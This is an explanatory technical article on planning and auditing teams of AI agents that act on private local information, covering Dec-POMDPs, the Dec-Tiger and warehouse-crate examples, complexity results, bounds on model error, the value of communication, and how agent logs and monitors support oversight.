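# Planning and auditing AI agent teams that act on private local information

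## Teams designed together that act on separate information

In many systems of cooperating machines, one developer writes the program for every agent, but there is no central controller. An agent is any program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, and each agent in the team acts on what it has observed itself. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives network routers, clusters of web servers, sensor networks, traffic lights and teams of robots as examples. The agents could in principle send everything they observe to one computer and let it decide, but bandwidth, battery power or distance often rules this out. Teams of language models have a similar problem, because each model works from the text and tool results it has received.

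Teams whose agents act on separate information are harder to plan and audit. The developer must decide in advance how each agent should behave when it cannot see what its teammates see. When something goes wrong, someone must reconstruct what happened from records that no single agent holds in full and that the developer may not hold either.

### Two robots and one crate

Suppose one developer has programmed two warehouse robots. Robot 1 works in aisle 1, robot 2 works in aisle 2, and each sees only its own aisle. A heavy crate stands where the aisles meet, and lifting it takes both robots. Every morning each robot looks down its aisle and either drives to the crate or stays put and shelves small boxes. Each aisle is clear on 80 per cent of mornings, independently of the other, and no robot can get through a blocked aisle. Lifting the crate earns the team 10 points. A robot that shelves boxes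 earns the team 2 points, and a robot that sets off for the crate but lifts nothing earns 0.

A sensible rule is for each robot to drive to the crate if its own aisle is clear and shelve boxes if it is blocked. Both aisles are clear on 64 per cent of mornings, and the team scores 10 points. On 32 per cent, only one is clear, so one robot waits alone at the crate while the other shelves boxes, and the team scores 2. On the remaining 4 per cent, both shelve boxes and the team scores 4. The average is 6.4 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 7.2 points, and no other pair of rules does better. If both robots always shelve boxes, the team scores 4.

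A controller with a view of both aisles would send the robots only when both were clear, and would average 7.84 points. This team averages 0.64 points less because its robots act on separate information. For the same reason, on about one morning in three, one robot waits at the crate and the other doesn't come, although neither has made a mistake.

The numbers are invented, but researchers have studied similar warehouses. In *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty*, Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2014) applied one general planner to three versions of a warehouse task. The planner produced division of labour, direct communication or signalling, depending on which behaviour each version rewarded. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a warehouse in which neither of two robots can tell from its own view how busy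 the aisles are. To find out, they must reach paired checkpoints at the same time.

### From one agent to a team

The standard model of such a team builds on two simpler ones. The first is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An example is a single robot with a camera that shows it the whole warehouse. At each step the robot observes the state, meaning every fact about the world that matters to the task. It picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember how it reached the present state.

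Now take the camera away. The robot gets only an observation, such as a reading from its own sensor, and different states can produce the same reading. The model is now a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The past has become useful, because earlier readings help to narrow down the state. A lone robot can compress that past into a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

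b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the first factor weights each prediction by how well it fits the new reading, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot can then discard the raw readings without losing anything.

This method fails when there is a second robot with its own sensor. The a in the formula now stands for both robots' actions and the o for both robots' observations, but robot 1 knows only its own action and observation. Robot 1 must also predict what robot 2 will do next, which depends on what robot 2 has seen. Oliehoek and Amato report that there is no known general way to compress one agent's history in such a team without risking a worse plan, although planners can safely merge some histories.

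The resulting model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Formally it is a list of nine items, ⟨D, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, h, b₀⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| D | The set of agents | Robots 1 and 2 |
| S | The set of possible states | Four: each aisle is clear or blocked |
| A | The joint actions, with one action for each agent | Drive or shelve, for each robot |
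| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | The chance that a blocked aisle clears by the next step |
| Ω | The joint observations, with one observation for each agent | "Clear" or "blocked", for each robot |
| O | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to | Each robot reads its own aisle, here without error |
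| R | The reward to the team for a joint action in a state | The 10, 2 and 0 points |
| h | The horizon, or number of steps | One decision each morning |
| b₀ | The probability of each state at the start | 0.64 for both clear, 0.16 for each mixed case, 0.04 for both blocked |

In the usual version, the agents act once before they observe anything. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that some authors add an opening observation. The robots' morning look down the aisle is an observation of this kind.

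In *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, Aras and Dutech (2014) describe a step in which the agents act together, the team earns its reward, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation before the next step begins. No agent observes a teammate's action or observation. Aras and Dutech let the agents see the reward, but Oliehoek and Amato do not, because a reward can reveal something about the hidden state and they want everything an agent learns to appear among its observations. This matters for auditing because, under Oliehoek and Amato's version, no agent's record contains the team's reward unless the developer put it there.

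Four definitions complete the model. The local history of an agent is the full sequence of its own actions and observations so far: (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A policy, πᵢ, is a rule that assigns an action to every local history agent i might have. A joint policy, π, is one such rule for each agent. Its value is the expected team reward, the average total over everything that might happen:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ]

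Here each aₜ is the joint action at step t. For the robots' drive-if-clear rule, V is 7.2, as calculated above. Planning means searching for the joint policy with the highest V, which is hard for all but small problems.

One computer can work out a plan that no one computer can run, because planning uses probabilities and requires no actual observations. The calculation requires how often aisle 2 is blocked, not whether it is blocked this morning, and what robot 2 will do in each case. The planner can then weigh every combination of histories and add up the rewards. Robot 1's action may depend only on robot 1's history. The planner must therefore reject "Drive only if both aisles are clear", which scores 7.84, because neither robot could follow it.

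Planning produces a separate set of instructions for each robot. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) represents these as trees, with an action at the root and a branch for each observation that might follow. Each tree depends only on its own robot's observations, so the developer can load it into that robot and let it run. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011), each agent has the whole joint policy and its own history during operation. Robot 1 may therefore carry a copy of robot 2's instructions and lack only the observations to which robot 2 applies them.

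Amato traces this division of labour to the economics of teams in the 1950s. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it as centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents learn with access to every agent's information and then act on their own.

### Histories, logs and traces

An agent's local history is what it received and did. A log is a stored record of that history, and it exists only if someone built the software to record it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured records that instrumentation generates while the agent runs, for example through wrappers around the functions it calls. The log omits any part of the history that the instrumentation misses. A trace combines the logs of a whole team in order.

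A history can escape the developer in three ways.

**The information was never recorded.** *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In a team, the gap often falls between agents. For example, agent A hands a task to agent B, B calls an outside service, and the log holds B's call without A's request. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that the log format omits everywhere it could matter, no number of entries can settle whether the agents kept the rule. Gaps are also ambiguous. If a log shows no human approval, perhaps nobody approved the action, or perhaps somebody did and the approval wasn't recorded.

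**It was recorded, but the developer cannot read it.** One reason is privacy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against keeping everything, because detailed logs expose workers' actions, users' content and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. Another reason is volume. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) grants that agents, unlike people, can automatically produce detailed records of their work, but points out that they operate at a speed and scale beyond traditional monitoring. The log may also belong to someone else. If a customer owns robot 2 and keeps its log on their own servers, the developer has to ask for it.

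A log entry can be wrong because a clock ran slow, software cut a field short, or someone edited the entry afterwards. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such edits in four levels: none; a log that accepts additions but no deletions; a log in which each entry is cryptographically tied to its neighbours, so that changing one breaks the links after it; and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident protection. Even the strongest level protects an entry only once it has been written, so an entry that was false from the start can still carry a valid signature.

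A log can be accurate even when a sensor is wrong. If robot 1's sensor reports a clear aisle as blocked, then "blocked" is part of the robot's local history, and a log that records it is correct. In a standard test problem that Oliehoek and Amato describe, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Each hears correctly with probability 0.85, so both are right only about 72 per cent of the time. A complete and accurate trace can therefore still leave the state of the world in doubt. This doubt does not arise in the crate example, because the two robots' observations together always reveal the full state.

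Even there, a developer can learn only a little from one log. Robot 1's log for a bad morning reads "aisle clear, drove to crate, nobody came". Suppose robot 2 breaks down on 5 per cent of mornings, whether or not its aisle is blocked. It then fails to appear on 24 per cent of mornings, made up of 20 per cent when its aisle is blocked and 4 per cent when the aisle is clear but it has broken down. The blocked aisle is enough to explain five in six of these absences, and robot 1's log doesn't show which absences are the exceptions. Robot 2's log would show this, if the developer can get it and trust it.

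### Before, during and after

A developer can oversee a team by planning before it starts, monitoring while it runs and auditing its logs afterwards. Nian and colleagues compare what is available at each stage, and the Dec-POMDP makes the comparison more precise.

Before the team starts, the developer can use the model and the joint policy to calculate the probability of any combination of the agents' histories, but has no data yet from the run itself. The plan is also easiest to change at this stage.

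While the team runs, a monitor can still stop an action. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay need not be an obstacle. Limited reach is a bigger problem, because a monitor can act only on information that reaches it in time, and it receives none from a robot out of radio range. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) accordingly treats real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures, each with its own privacy risks.

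Afterwards, an auditor can compare robot 1's log with robot 2's. Neither robot could do this, and the monitor may not have had time. The auditor cannot undo the damage or recover information that nobody recorded.

An auditor can use the plan to check an agent's actions. If a policy involves no chance, an agent's observations determine its actions, so an auditor with robot 2's policy and a log of its observations can work out what it should have done and compare that with what it did. A mismatch points to a fault in the robot or in the log. This works as long as the auditor can look up the action the policy prescribes, but a language model has no table of prescribed actions and may respond differently to the same input.

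### What the model takes for granted

All of this rests on assumptions that may not hold for real teams, including that the agents share a single reward. If each agent has its own reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. Oliehoek and Amato explain that such a game has no best joint policy to compute, only equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them. Agents from the same developer may still have different goals, particularly if they have learned their behaviour.

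Planners also assume that their model of the world is correct, and Amato and colleagues say that the vast majority of work on Dec-POMDPs assumes every agent knows that model. In the crate example, if each aisle is actually clear on only 30 per cent of mornings, the drive-if-clear rule averages 3.7 points, less than the 4 the robots would earn by ignoring the crate. The robots would keep following the rule anyway, because their plan was fixed in advance.

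The last assumption is that the channels of observation are fixed. Agents in a Dec-POMDP can communicate only through actions and observations that the developer wrote into the model. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark. If the robots can affect each other's sensors in a way the developer left out, the plan doesn't account for it, and the logs may have no field for it.

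Several kinds of evidence show how such teams perform. A theorem applies to every team that meets its assumptions, but only to those teams. Simulations can be scored exactly because the experimenter knows the true state, though they model only small artificial worlds. Experiments on language-model teams, and on reading their logs, test agents whose policies nobody can write down, using tasks the experimenter has chosen. Aircraft, robotaxis and commercial agent teams provide evidence from real use, where records are seldom complete. The forensic investigation of OpenAI's test agents in 2026 examines one case in detail and does not show how common such cases are. Risk frameworks and laws set out what developers ought to record, but do not establish whether those records would be enough.

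## What theory says about planning a team in advance

In offline planning, the developer computes the whole joint policy before the team starts. The crate problem was small enough to solve by hand because each robot had one look and one decision. With a few more steps, there are too many possible plans for any computer to check. Theorists have proved that no method avoids this problem in every case, but they have found restricted kinds of team for which planning is easier. Their results assume a correct model of the world, so the developer has to calculate the effect of a wrong model separately.

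### Two agents and a tiger

The usual test problem is the tiger problem mentioned earlier, known as Dec-Tiger. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted it from a single-agent puzzle. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, with both arrangements equally likely. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other.

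The team's reward depends on what both agents do:

| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door and the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger door and the other listens | −101 |

These six rows cover every case because swapping the doors or the agents doesn't change the result. The penalty for opening the tiger door together is about half the penalty for opening it alone. The agents therefore do better by acting alike, even when both are wrong, so each agent's best action depends on what its teammate has probably heard.

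When either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors with equal probability and the problem continues. Both agents then hear a random sound. As Oliehoek and colleagues note, neither agent observes the attack or the penalty. An agent that was listening when the door opened cannot tell that the sounds it heard earlier are now useless.

Suppose the team has three steps. If both agents listen once and then open the door away from the sound, they score −12.2 points on average on the opening step. They hear the sound on different sides 25.5 per cent of the time, and then they open different doors and lose 100 points.

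A more cautious plan is for each agent to listen twice and open a door only if both sounds agree, choosing the door away from the sound. If the sounds disagree, the agent listens again. An agent hears two correct sounds with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. The third step then works out as follows:

| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
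|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.44 |
| Both open the tiger door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.32 |
| One opens the tiger door, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.13 |

The contributions add up to 9.19. The two earlier listening steps subtract 4 points, so the plan is worth 5.19. A team that never opened a door would score −6.

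Mistakes are easy to make when writing down such a plan. Aras and Dutech print this one as a table of observations and actions, but in their table, an agent that has heard the tiger twice behind the same door opens that door. Agents that followed the table literally would average about −70.6 points and could not discover the mistake from their observations.

### Counting the plans

The simplest way to find the best plan is to list every joint policy and calculate the value of each. The list can leave out policies that involve chance. If one agent picks its actions partly at random while its teammates' policies stay fixed, the team's value is an average over that agent's deterministic policies, so at least one of them must be as good as the average. Replacing each agent's policy with such a deterministic one, one agent at a time, gives a deterministic joint policy that is no worse. Oliehoek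 and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a best joint policy that is deterministic.

The list can also ignore an agent's record of its own actions, since its observations determine them under a deterministic policy. This greatly reduces the number of policies. At horizon 3, a Dec-Tiger agent has 43 possible histories of actions and observations, and three choices for each would give 3⁴³ policies. Most of these differ only in what the agent would do after actions it never takes.

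What remains is one action for each sequence of observations. The agent needs one action for the first step, two for the second (one for each sound) and four for the third, which makes seven. In general it needs 2ʰ − 1 actions with three choices for each, so there are 3^(2ʰ − 1) policies per agent. The joint policies number the square of that:

| Horizon | Actions to fix | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Time at a million a second |
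|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 | Under a millisecond |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 14.3 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 years |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ years |

Each extra step squares the number of policies per agent and then triples it. An extra agent increases the number of joint policies by less. At horizon 3, adding a third agent would multiply the 4.8 million joint policies by 2,187, whereas adding a fourth step would multiply them by about 43 million. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because the horizon is in the exponent of an exponent.

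Dec-Tiger is also unusually small. At horizon h, an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| observations has |A|^((|Ω|ʰ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1)) policies. Each Dec-Tiger agent has two possible observations, so its policy specifies seven actions at horizon 3. With ten possible observations, it would specify 111.

### Why no method is fast on every problem

A good planner does not have to try every plan, but no planner can be fast on every problem. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) studied the problem of deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least a target K over a given horizon, where the horizon is smaller than the number of states. They proved that this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP) when there are two or more agents.

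NEXP is the class of questions for which a computer could verify a correct "yes" answer in exponential time. A complete question is at least as hard as every other question in the class. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every such planning problem in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved the same for the better-known NP-complete problems. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time, but this is unproved.

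Planning for a single agent is easier than planning for a team. It takes polynomial time if the agent sees the full state, but exact methods take exponential time in the worst case if the agent sees only part of it.

Bernstein and colleagues show that the question belongs to NEXP by observing that a computer could guess a joint policy, write it down and calculate its value in exponential time. They then turn a puzzle about floor tiles into a planning problem to show that no problem in NEXP is harder.

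The puzzle gives a square floor, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may lie next to or below which others. A specified type must go in the top left corner. The question is whether the tiles can fill the whole floor without breaking a rule. The floor can be much larger than its description. If it has 1,024 squares on each side, ten binary digits are enough for each coordinate, but the floor has 1,048,576 squares. Complexity theorists already knew that this puzzle was NEXP-complete.

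In the planning version, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one binary digit at a time, which takes 40 steps for this floor. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the two answers could not come from the same correctly tiled floor, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that cannot lie side by side for neighbouring squares. Otherwise the team scores 0. The model stays small because the environment only has to track whether the squares were the same, adjacent or in the corner, not which squares they were.

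Neither agent knows which square its teammate was given, so they can be sure of scoring 0 only if both carry the same complete and correct tiling. A joint policy worth 0 therefore exists exactly when a correct tiling exists, and a fast planner could be used to solve the puzzle quickly. The difficulty comes from questioning the agents separately, since a controller that saw both squares would need only two tiles that fit each other.

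Facts hidden from the whole team make planning harder, but planning is hard even without them. In the crate problem, the robots' observations together reveal the full state, and a Dec-POMDP with this property is called a Dec-MDP. Bernstein and colleagues extend their proof to Dec-MDPs by adding a third agent that sees everything but can neither act on it nor tell the others. The three agents' observations then reveal the full state without helping the first two. This proof left the two-agent case open. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a further proof from Bernstein's group that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete.

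### Endless tasks and near-best plans

A warehouse fleet has no natural last step. Without one, it is undecidable whether some joint policy is worth at least K, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Bernstein and colleagues derive this from a result by Madani, Hanks and Condon, who proved the problem undecidable for a single agent with a partial view. A single agent is a team of one, so an algorithm that worked for all teams would have to solve that case too. Developers can still plan for a fixed number of steps and then plan again. Oliehoek and colleagues mention two other options, accepting an approximate answer or fixing the size of each agent's controller and looking for the best plan within that limit.

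Finding a plan that is guaranteed to be nearly the best can be as hard as finding the best one, as the tile puzzle shows. Suppose a planner must return a plan whose expected penalty is at most twice the smallest possible. If the floor can be tiled, the smallest penalty is 0, and twice 0 is still 0, so the planner has to find a perfect tiling. The same is true if the plan's penalty may be up to a thousand times the smallest.

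The tile argument rules out a promise to come within a fixed number of points of the best score only if the promise is extremely precise. On a floor that cannot be tiled, a team might fail on as few as one of the n⁴ pairs of squares, where n is the number of squares on a side. For the floor above, that is about one pair in a trillion. In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) concluded more broadly that some of the complexity bounds on coordination hold even for approximate methods. Goldman and Zilberstein summarise the result as showing that approximating the best offline plan for a Dec-MDP is still a NEXP problem.

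Planners can avoid the difficulty by giving up the guarantee of finding the best joint policy. Nair and colleagues hold every agent's policy fixed except one, find the best policy for that agent, and move on to the next. The search always ends in a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, but that policy may be far from the best. In the crate problem, suppose both robots begin by always shelving boxes. If either one drove to the crate by itself, it would earn nothing there and give up 2 points, so neither changes. The search stops at 4 points, although the robots could earn 7.2 if both switched to the drive-if-clear rule together.

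### Restrictions that make planning easier

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for kinds of teams that are easier to plan for. The most useful restriction is independence. Transitions are independent if each agent has its own part of the state, which changes only in response to that agent's actions. Observations are independent if what each agent sees depends only on its own part of the state and its own actions.

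In one example, two rovers must meet on a grid. If each rover only moves and reads its own position, their transitions and observations are both independent. If the rovers can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, their transitions are no longer independent. If one rover carries a torch that changes what the other can see, their observations are no longer independent.

When a Dec-MDP has both kinds of independence, each agent always knows its own part of the state exactly. Goldman and Zilberstein also prove that an agent's policy needs only its current local state and the step number, not the history of how it got there. One rover's past route gives it no information about the other rover, since neither can affect the other. Everything it can predict about its teammate follows from the plan and the time.

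For a rover with 20 possible positions and ten steps to plan, a full policy tree has about 539 billion entries, while a table indexed by position and step number has 200. The table also makes the rover easier to audit, because an auditor can look up what it should have done at step 8 from its position at that step, without the seven earlier readings.

Even then, the number of possible tables is exponential, and the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody knows a fast way of finding one in every case. Planning becomes polynomial only with further restrictions:

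| Kind of team | Finding the best plan | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| General Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Nothing |
| Dec-MDP in which the team must reach a goal | NEXP-complete | Facts that no agent can observe, and most rewards along the way |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete | Facts that no agent can observe, and any way for one agent to alter another's surroundings or readings |
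| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete (polynomial time) | Also a choice of goals, rewards along the way and differences in cost |
| The same, with several goals | P-complete if changing goals never pays | Also any situation in which an agent would do better to switch |

With one goal and equal costs, the team problem splits into a separate problem for each rover. Each takes the route to the lander that it expects to be shortest, without needing to coordinate. With several possible meeting places, the planner works out the best routes to each and compares them. This is safe only if no rover will do better by changing its destination on the way. For example, a rover heading for site A might keep slipping and end up beside site B. It might then be worth trying B in case the other rover has drifted there too, but separate route plans do not allow for that switch.

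Goldman and Zilberstein show that a Dec-MDP without independence is as hard to solve with a goal as without one, because the agents may still need their whole histories. They left open whether independence helps when some facts are hidden from the entire team.

A designer can sometimes make robots independent by giving each one its own zone and equipment. The reward may still depend on what both robots do, so the crate problem qualifies as long as lifting one crate does not change what the robots find later. However, the robots then cannot clear each other's paths or leave marks for each other to read, and those abilities may be the reason for having a team. Dec-Tiger does not qualify because no agent ever sees where the tiger is, and when one agent opens a door, the next sound the other hears is meaningless.

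### What a hardness result leaves open

NEXP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest problems grows with their size, so it does not show that any particular warehouse is hard to plan for. Dec-Tiger at horizon 4 has about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies, but *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) reports finding an optimal one in 72 seconds. The method treats a policy as a selection from the possible sequences of actions and observations. Each agent has 777 of these sequences at horizon 4, and a deterministic policy uses 15 of them. A solver can discard most combinations of sequences without examining them, although the method's worst case is still very bad.

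Goldman and Zilberstein note that the complexity of planning can fall to NP if the horizon is much shorter than the number of states. A developer who replans every few steps may therefore face much easier problems than one who plans a full day at once, though the short plans may be worse.

Hardness also doesn't measure how much a team loses by using a simple plan, because the theorem holds whether the best plan is slightly better than an obvious one or much better. The theorem applies to any way of computing plans, including asking a language model to write them. No method can be both fast and optimal on every problem, but it may still do well on the problems a developer has. Simulations and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. An easy planning problem isn't evidence that a team is safe, because the planner may have solved the wrong model.

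### When the model is wrong

Suppose each tiger agent's probability of hearing correctly has fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, but the model still uses 0.85. The agents follow the same plan, listening twice and opening a door if the two sounds agree. Each agent now hears two correct sounds with probability 0.5625, two wrong ones with probability 0.0625, and one of each with probability 0.375.

Both agents open the treasure door in 31.6 per cent of runs, down from 52.2. They open different doors in 7.0 per cent, up from 3.3. In 4.7 per cent, up from 1.1, one agent opens the tiger door while the other listens. The third step is worth −2.12 points, down from 9.19. Including the points lost by listening, the whole plan is worth −6.12, slightly less than the −6 for never opening a door. At an accuracy of 0.80, halfway through the wear, the plan is worth about −0.1, so it has lost roughly half of its advantage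 over never opening a door.

The agents cannot notice this from their rewards, because they don't observe any. Someone could find evidence of it by comparing the agents' logs with the model, though a single run would not be enough. With the modelled hearing accuracy of 0.85, an agent's two sounds agree on 74.5 per cent of runs, but with an accuracy of 0.75 they agree on 62.5 per cent. Over a hundred runs, the logs would show about 63 agreements instead of the expected 75 or so.

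The damage from model error has a general upper bound when rewards are scaled so that the team earns between 0 and 1 at each step, the model has the right starting probabilities, and its error per step is at most ε. This means that, for every state and joint action, the model's reward is within ε of the true reward, and its probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. An event can involve the new state and all the agents' observations together.

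Now imagine two copies of the team following the same joint policy, one in the modelled world and one in the real world. It is always possible to match up the random outcomes so that two copies in the same situation separate with probability at most ε at each step. Until they separate, every agent has the same history in both worlds and therefore takes the same action. By step t there have been t − 1 chances to separate, so the probability that the copies have done so is at most (t − 1)ε. Copies that have separated can differ in reward by at most 1, and copies that have not can differ by at most ε. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most

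(t − 1)ε + ε = tε

Adding this up over h steps gives

ε(1 + 2 + … + h) = ε·h(h + 1)/2

The plan's real value can fall short of its predicted value by at most this much. The loss relative to the best plan for the real world could be up to twice as large, because the planner may have overestimated the value of the plan it chose and underestimated the value of the best one.

The limit on lost reward grows with roughly the square of the horizon, since an early mistake can spoil every later step. With an error of 1 per cent, a ten-step plan can lose at most 0.55 out of a possible 10 points, and a hundred-step plan at most 50.5 out of 100. From 199 steps on, the limit is at least as large as the greatest possible total reward, so it no longer rules out losing all of it.

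The formula can also be very loose. In the tiger example, the probability that both agents hear correctly falls from 0.7225 to 0.5625, and no other event's probability changes by more than this, so ε is 0.16. The rewards run from −101 to 20, a range of 121 points. The formula therefore gives a maximum loss of 0.16 × 6 × 121, or about 116 points, while the actual loss was 11.3. A developer can use the formula to show that a small error is harmless over a short horizon, but not to predict how large the loss from an error will be.

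The formula does not protect against events that the model leaves out. Suppose a door can jam, or an agent's microphone can fail and return silence. The formula would still hold if ε included the probability of these events and the rewards stayed within the assumed range. But a developer who has not thought of a jammed door cannot estimate how often it happens, and an accident may be worse than the worst outcome in the reward table. The plan may also lack an action for such an event. Each agent's policy tree has branches for "tiger left" and "tiger right" but none for silence, so the agent's response to silence depends on whatever other software it runs, a problem that operators of real fleets have encountered.

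## What theory says about sharing information between agents

The tiger agents lose points mainly because neither knows what the other has heard. If they could tell each other, they would do much better, and their developer would have an easier planning problem. How much agents gain from communicating depends on the task and the communication channel. Even without a channel, agents can sometimes inform each other through their actions.

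### What a message is worth

In the tiger problem with only two steps, both agents begin by listening, which loses the team 2 points. If they cannot communicate, their best second step is to listen again, for a total of −4. If both instead open the door away from the single sound each has heard, that step averages −12.2 points, as before. If one opens that door while the other listens, the step averages 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5.

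Now the agents can tell each other what they heard after the first step. If both heard the sound from the same door, they both open the other one. If they heard it from different doors, the evidence cancels out and they listen again.

| Sounds | Probability | Second step | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.7225 | Both open the treasure door | +20 | +14.450 |
| Both wrong | 0.0225 | Both open the tiger door | −50 | −1.125 |
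| One of each | 0.2550 | Both listen | −2 | −0.510 |

The second step is now worth 12.815 points, and the whole plan is worth 10.815. The value of communication is how much more the best plan earns with messages than without them, which here is 10.8 − (−4), or about 14.8 points. With free messages and a correct model, this value cannot be negative, because the agents could always ignore what they receive. It can be small, however, and in the crate problem it is only 0.64 points.

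Messages usually use battery power or time, or risk being overheard, so the developer has to weigh these drawbacks against what each message adds. Suppose only agent 1 reports its sound, and both agents open the door away from that sound. The second step averages 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 points, and the plan is worth 7.5. The first report therefore adds 11.5 points, because it lets the agents act alike, while the second adds only 3.3. If each report lowers the score by 5 points, the team does best with one report, and agent 2 should follow it even when its own sound disagrees.

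The agents could reduce messages further by agreeing that agent 1 sends one only when it hears the tiger on the left. Silence would then mean "right", and agent 1 would send a message only half the time. This works only if no message gets lost. Half of agent 1's reports would also leave no entry in a record of messages sent.

### A coordinator that sees only shared information

Many teams share only some of their information. Robots might upload their readings once an hour, for example, or announce what they are doing but not what they see. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gave a general method of planning for such teams. Earlier researchers had used versions of it for particular arrangements, such as agents that learn the full state after a delay, as *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) recounts.

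In the model, each agent has a private memory, and all agents can read a shared one. After each action, an agent copies some of its observations and actions into the shared memory, following a protocol that the developer fixed in advance. Nothing is ever removed from the shared memory. For example, a protocol might have agents share everything after a delay of s steps, or share their actions but never their observations.

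The planner then imagines a coordinator that can read only the shared memory, which holds the team's common information. The coordinator doesn't know what each agent has seen privately, so it cannot sensibly pick the agents' actions. It picks a prescription for each agent instead, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might know privately. "Drive if your aisle is clear, otherwise shelve boxes" is a prescription. The method works as follows:

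1. The coordinator holds a belief about the state of the world and about everything the agents know privately.
2. It uses this belief to choose one prescription for each agent.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and acts.
4. The agents add new data to the shared memory, and the coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule, taking into account the prescriptions it has issued.

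This turns the team problem into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The hidden state now includes the agents' private information, an action is a set of prescriptions, and an observation is the information just added to the shared memory. The planner can use standard POMDP methods, working backwards from the last step.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the best plan for the coordinator performs exactly as well as the best plan for the original team. The coordinator uses only information that every agent has, so each agent can do the coordinator's calculations itself and arrive at the same prescriptions as the others. The team therefore doesn't need to build a coordinator.

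In the smallest example, two agents each see a shared binary signal and a private one, then choose between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible policies, so a planner that tries every pair must evaluate 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately. For each value, each agent has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator evaluates 16 pairs per value, or 32 in total.

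The method saves more computation when the agents keep less information private. By the fourth step of the tiger problem, an agent that has only listened has heard one of eight possible sequences of sounds. If the agents share no sounds, each has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible prescriptions, and the coordinator faces 43 million pairs. If they share every sound one step late, only the latest sound is private, and there are 81 pairs. If they share every sound immediately, a prescription is a single action, and there are nine pairs. A team that shares nothing still fits the model, so the hardness result of Bernstein and colleagues still applies to the method.

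Like the coordinator, a developer who can read the shared data but not the private data knows the rule each agent follows but not which action it will take. For example, the developer does not know whether robot 1 will drive to the crate today.

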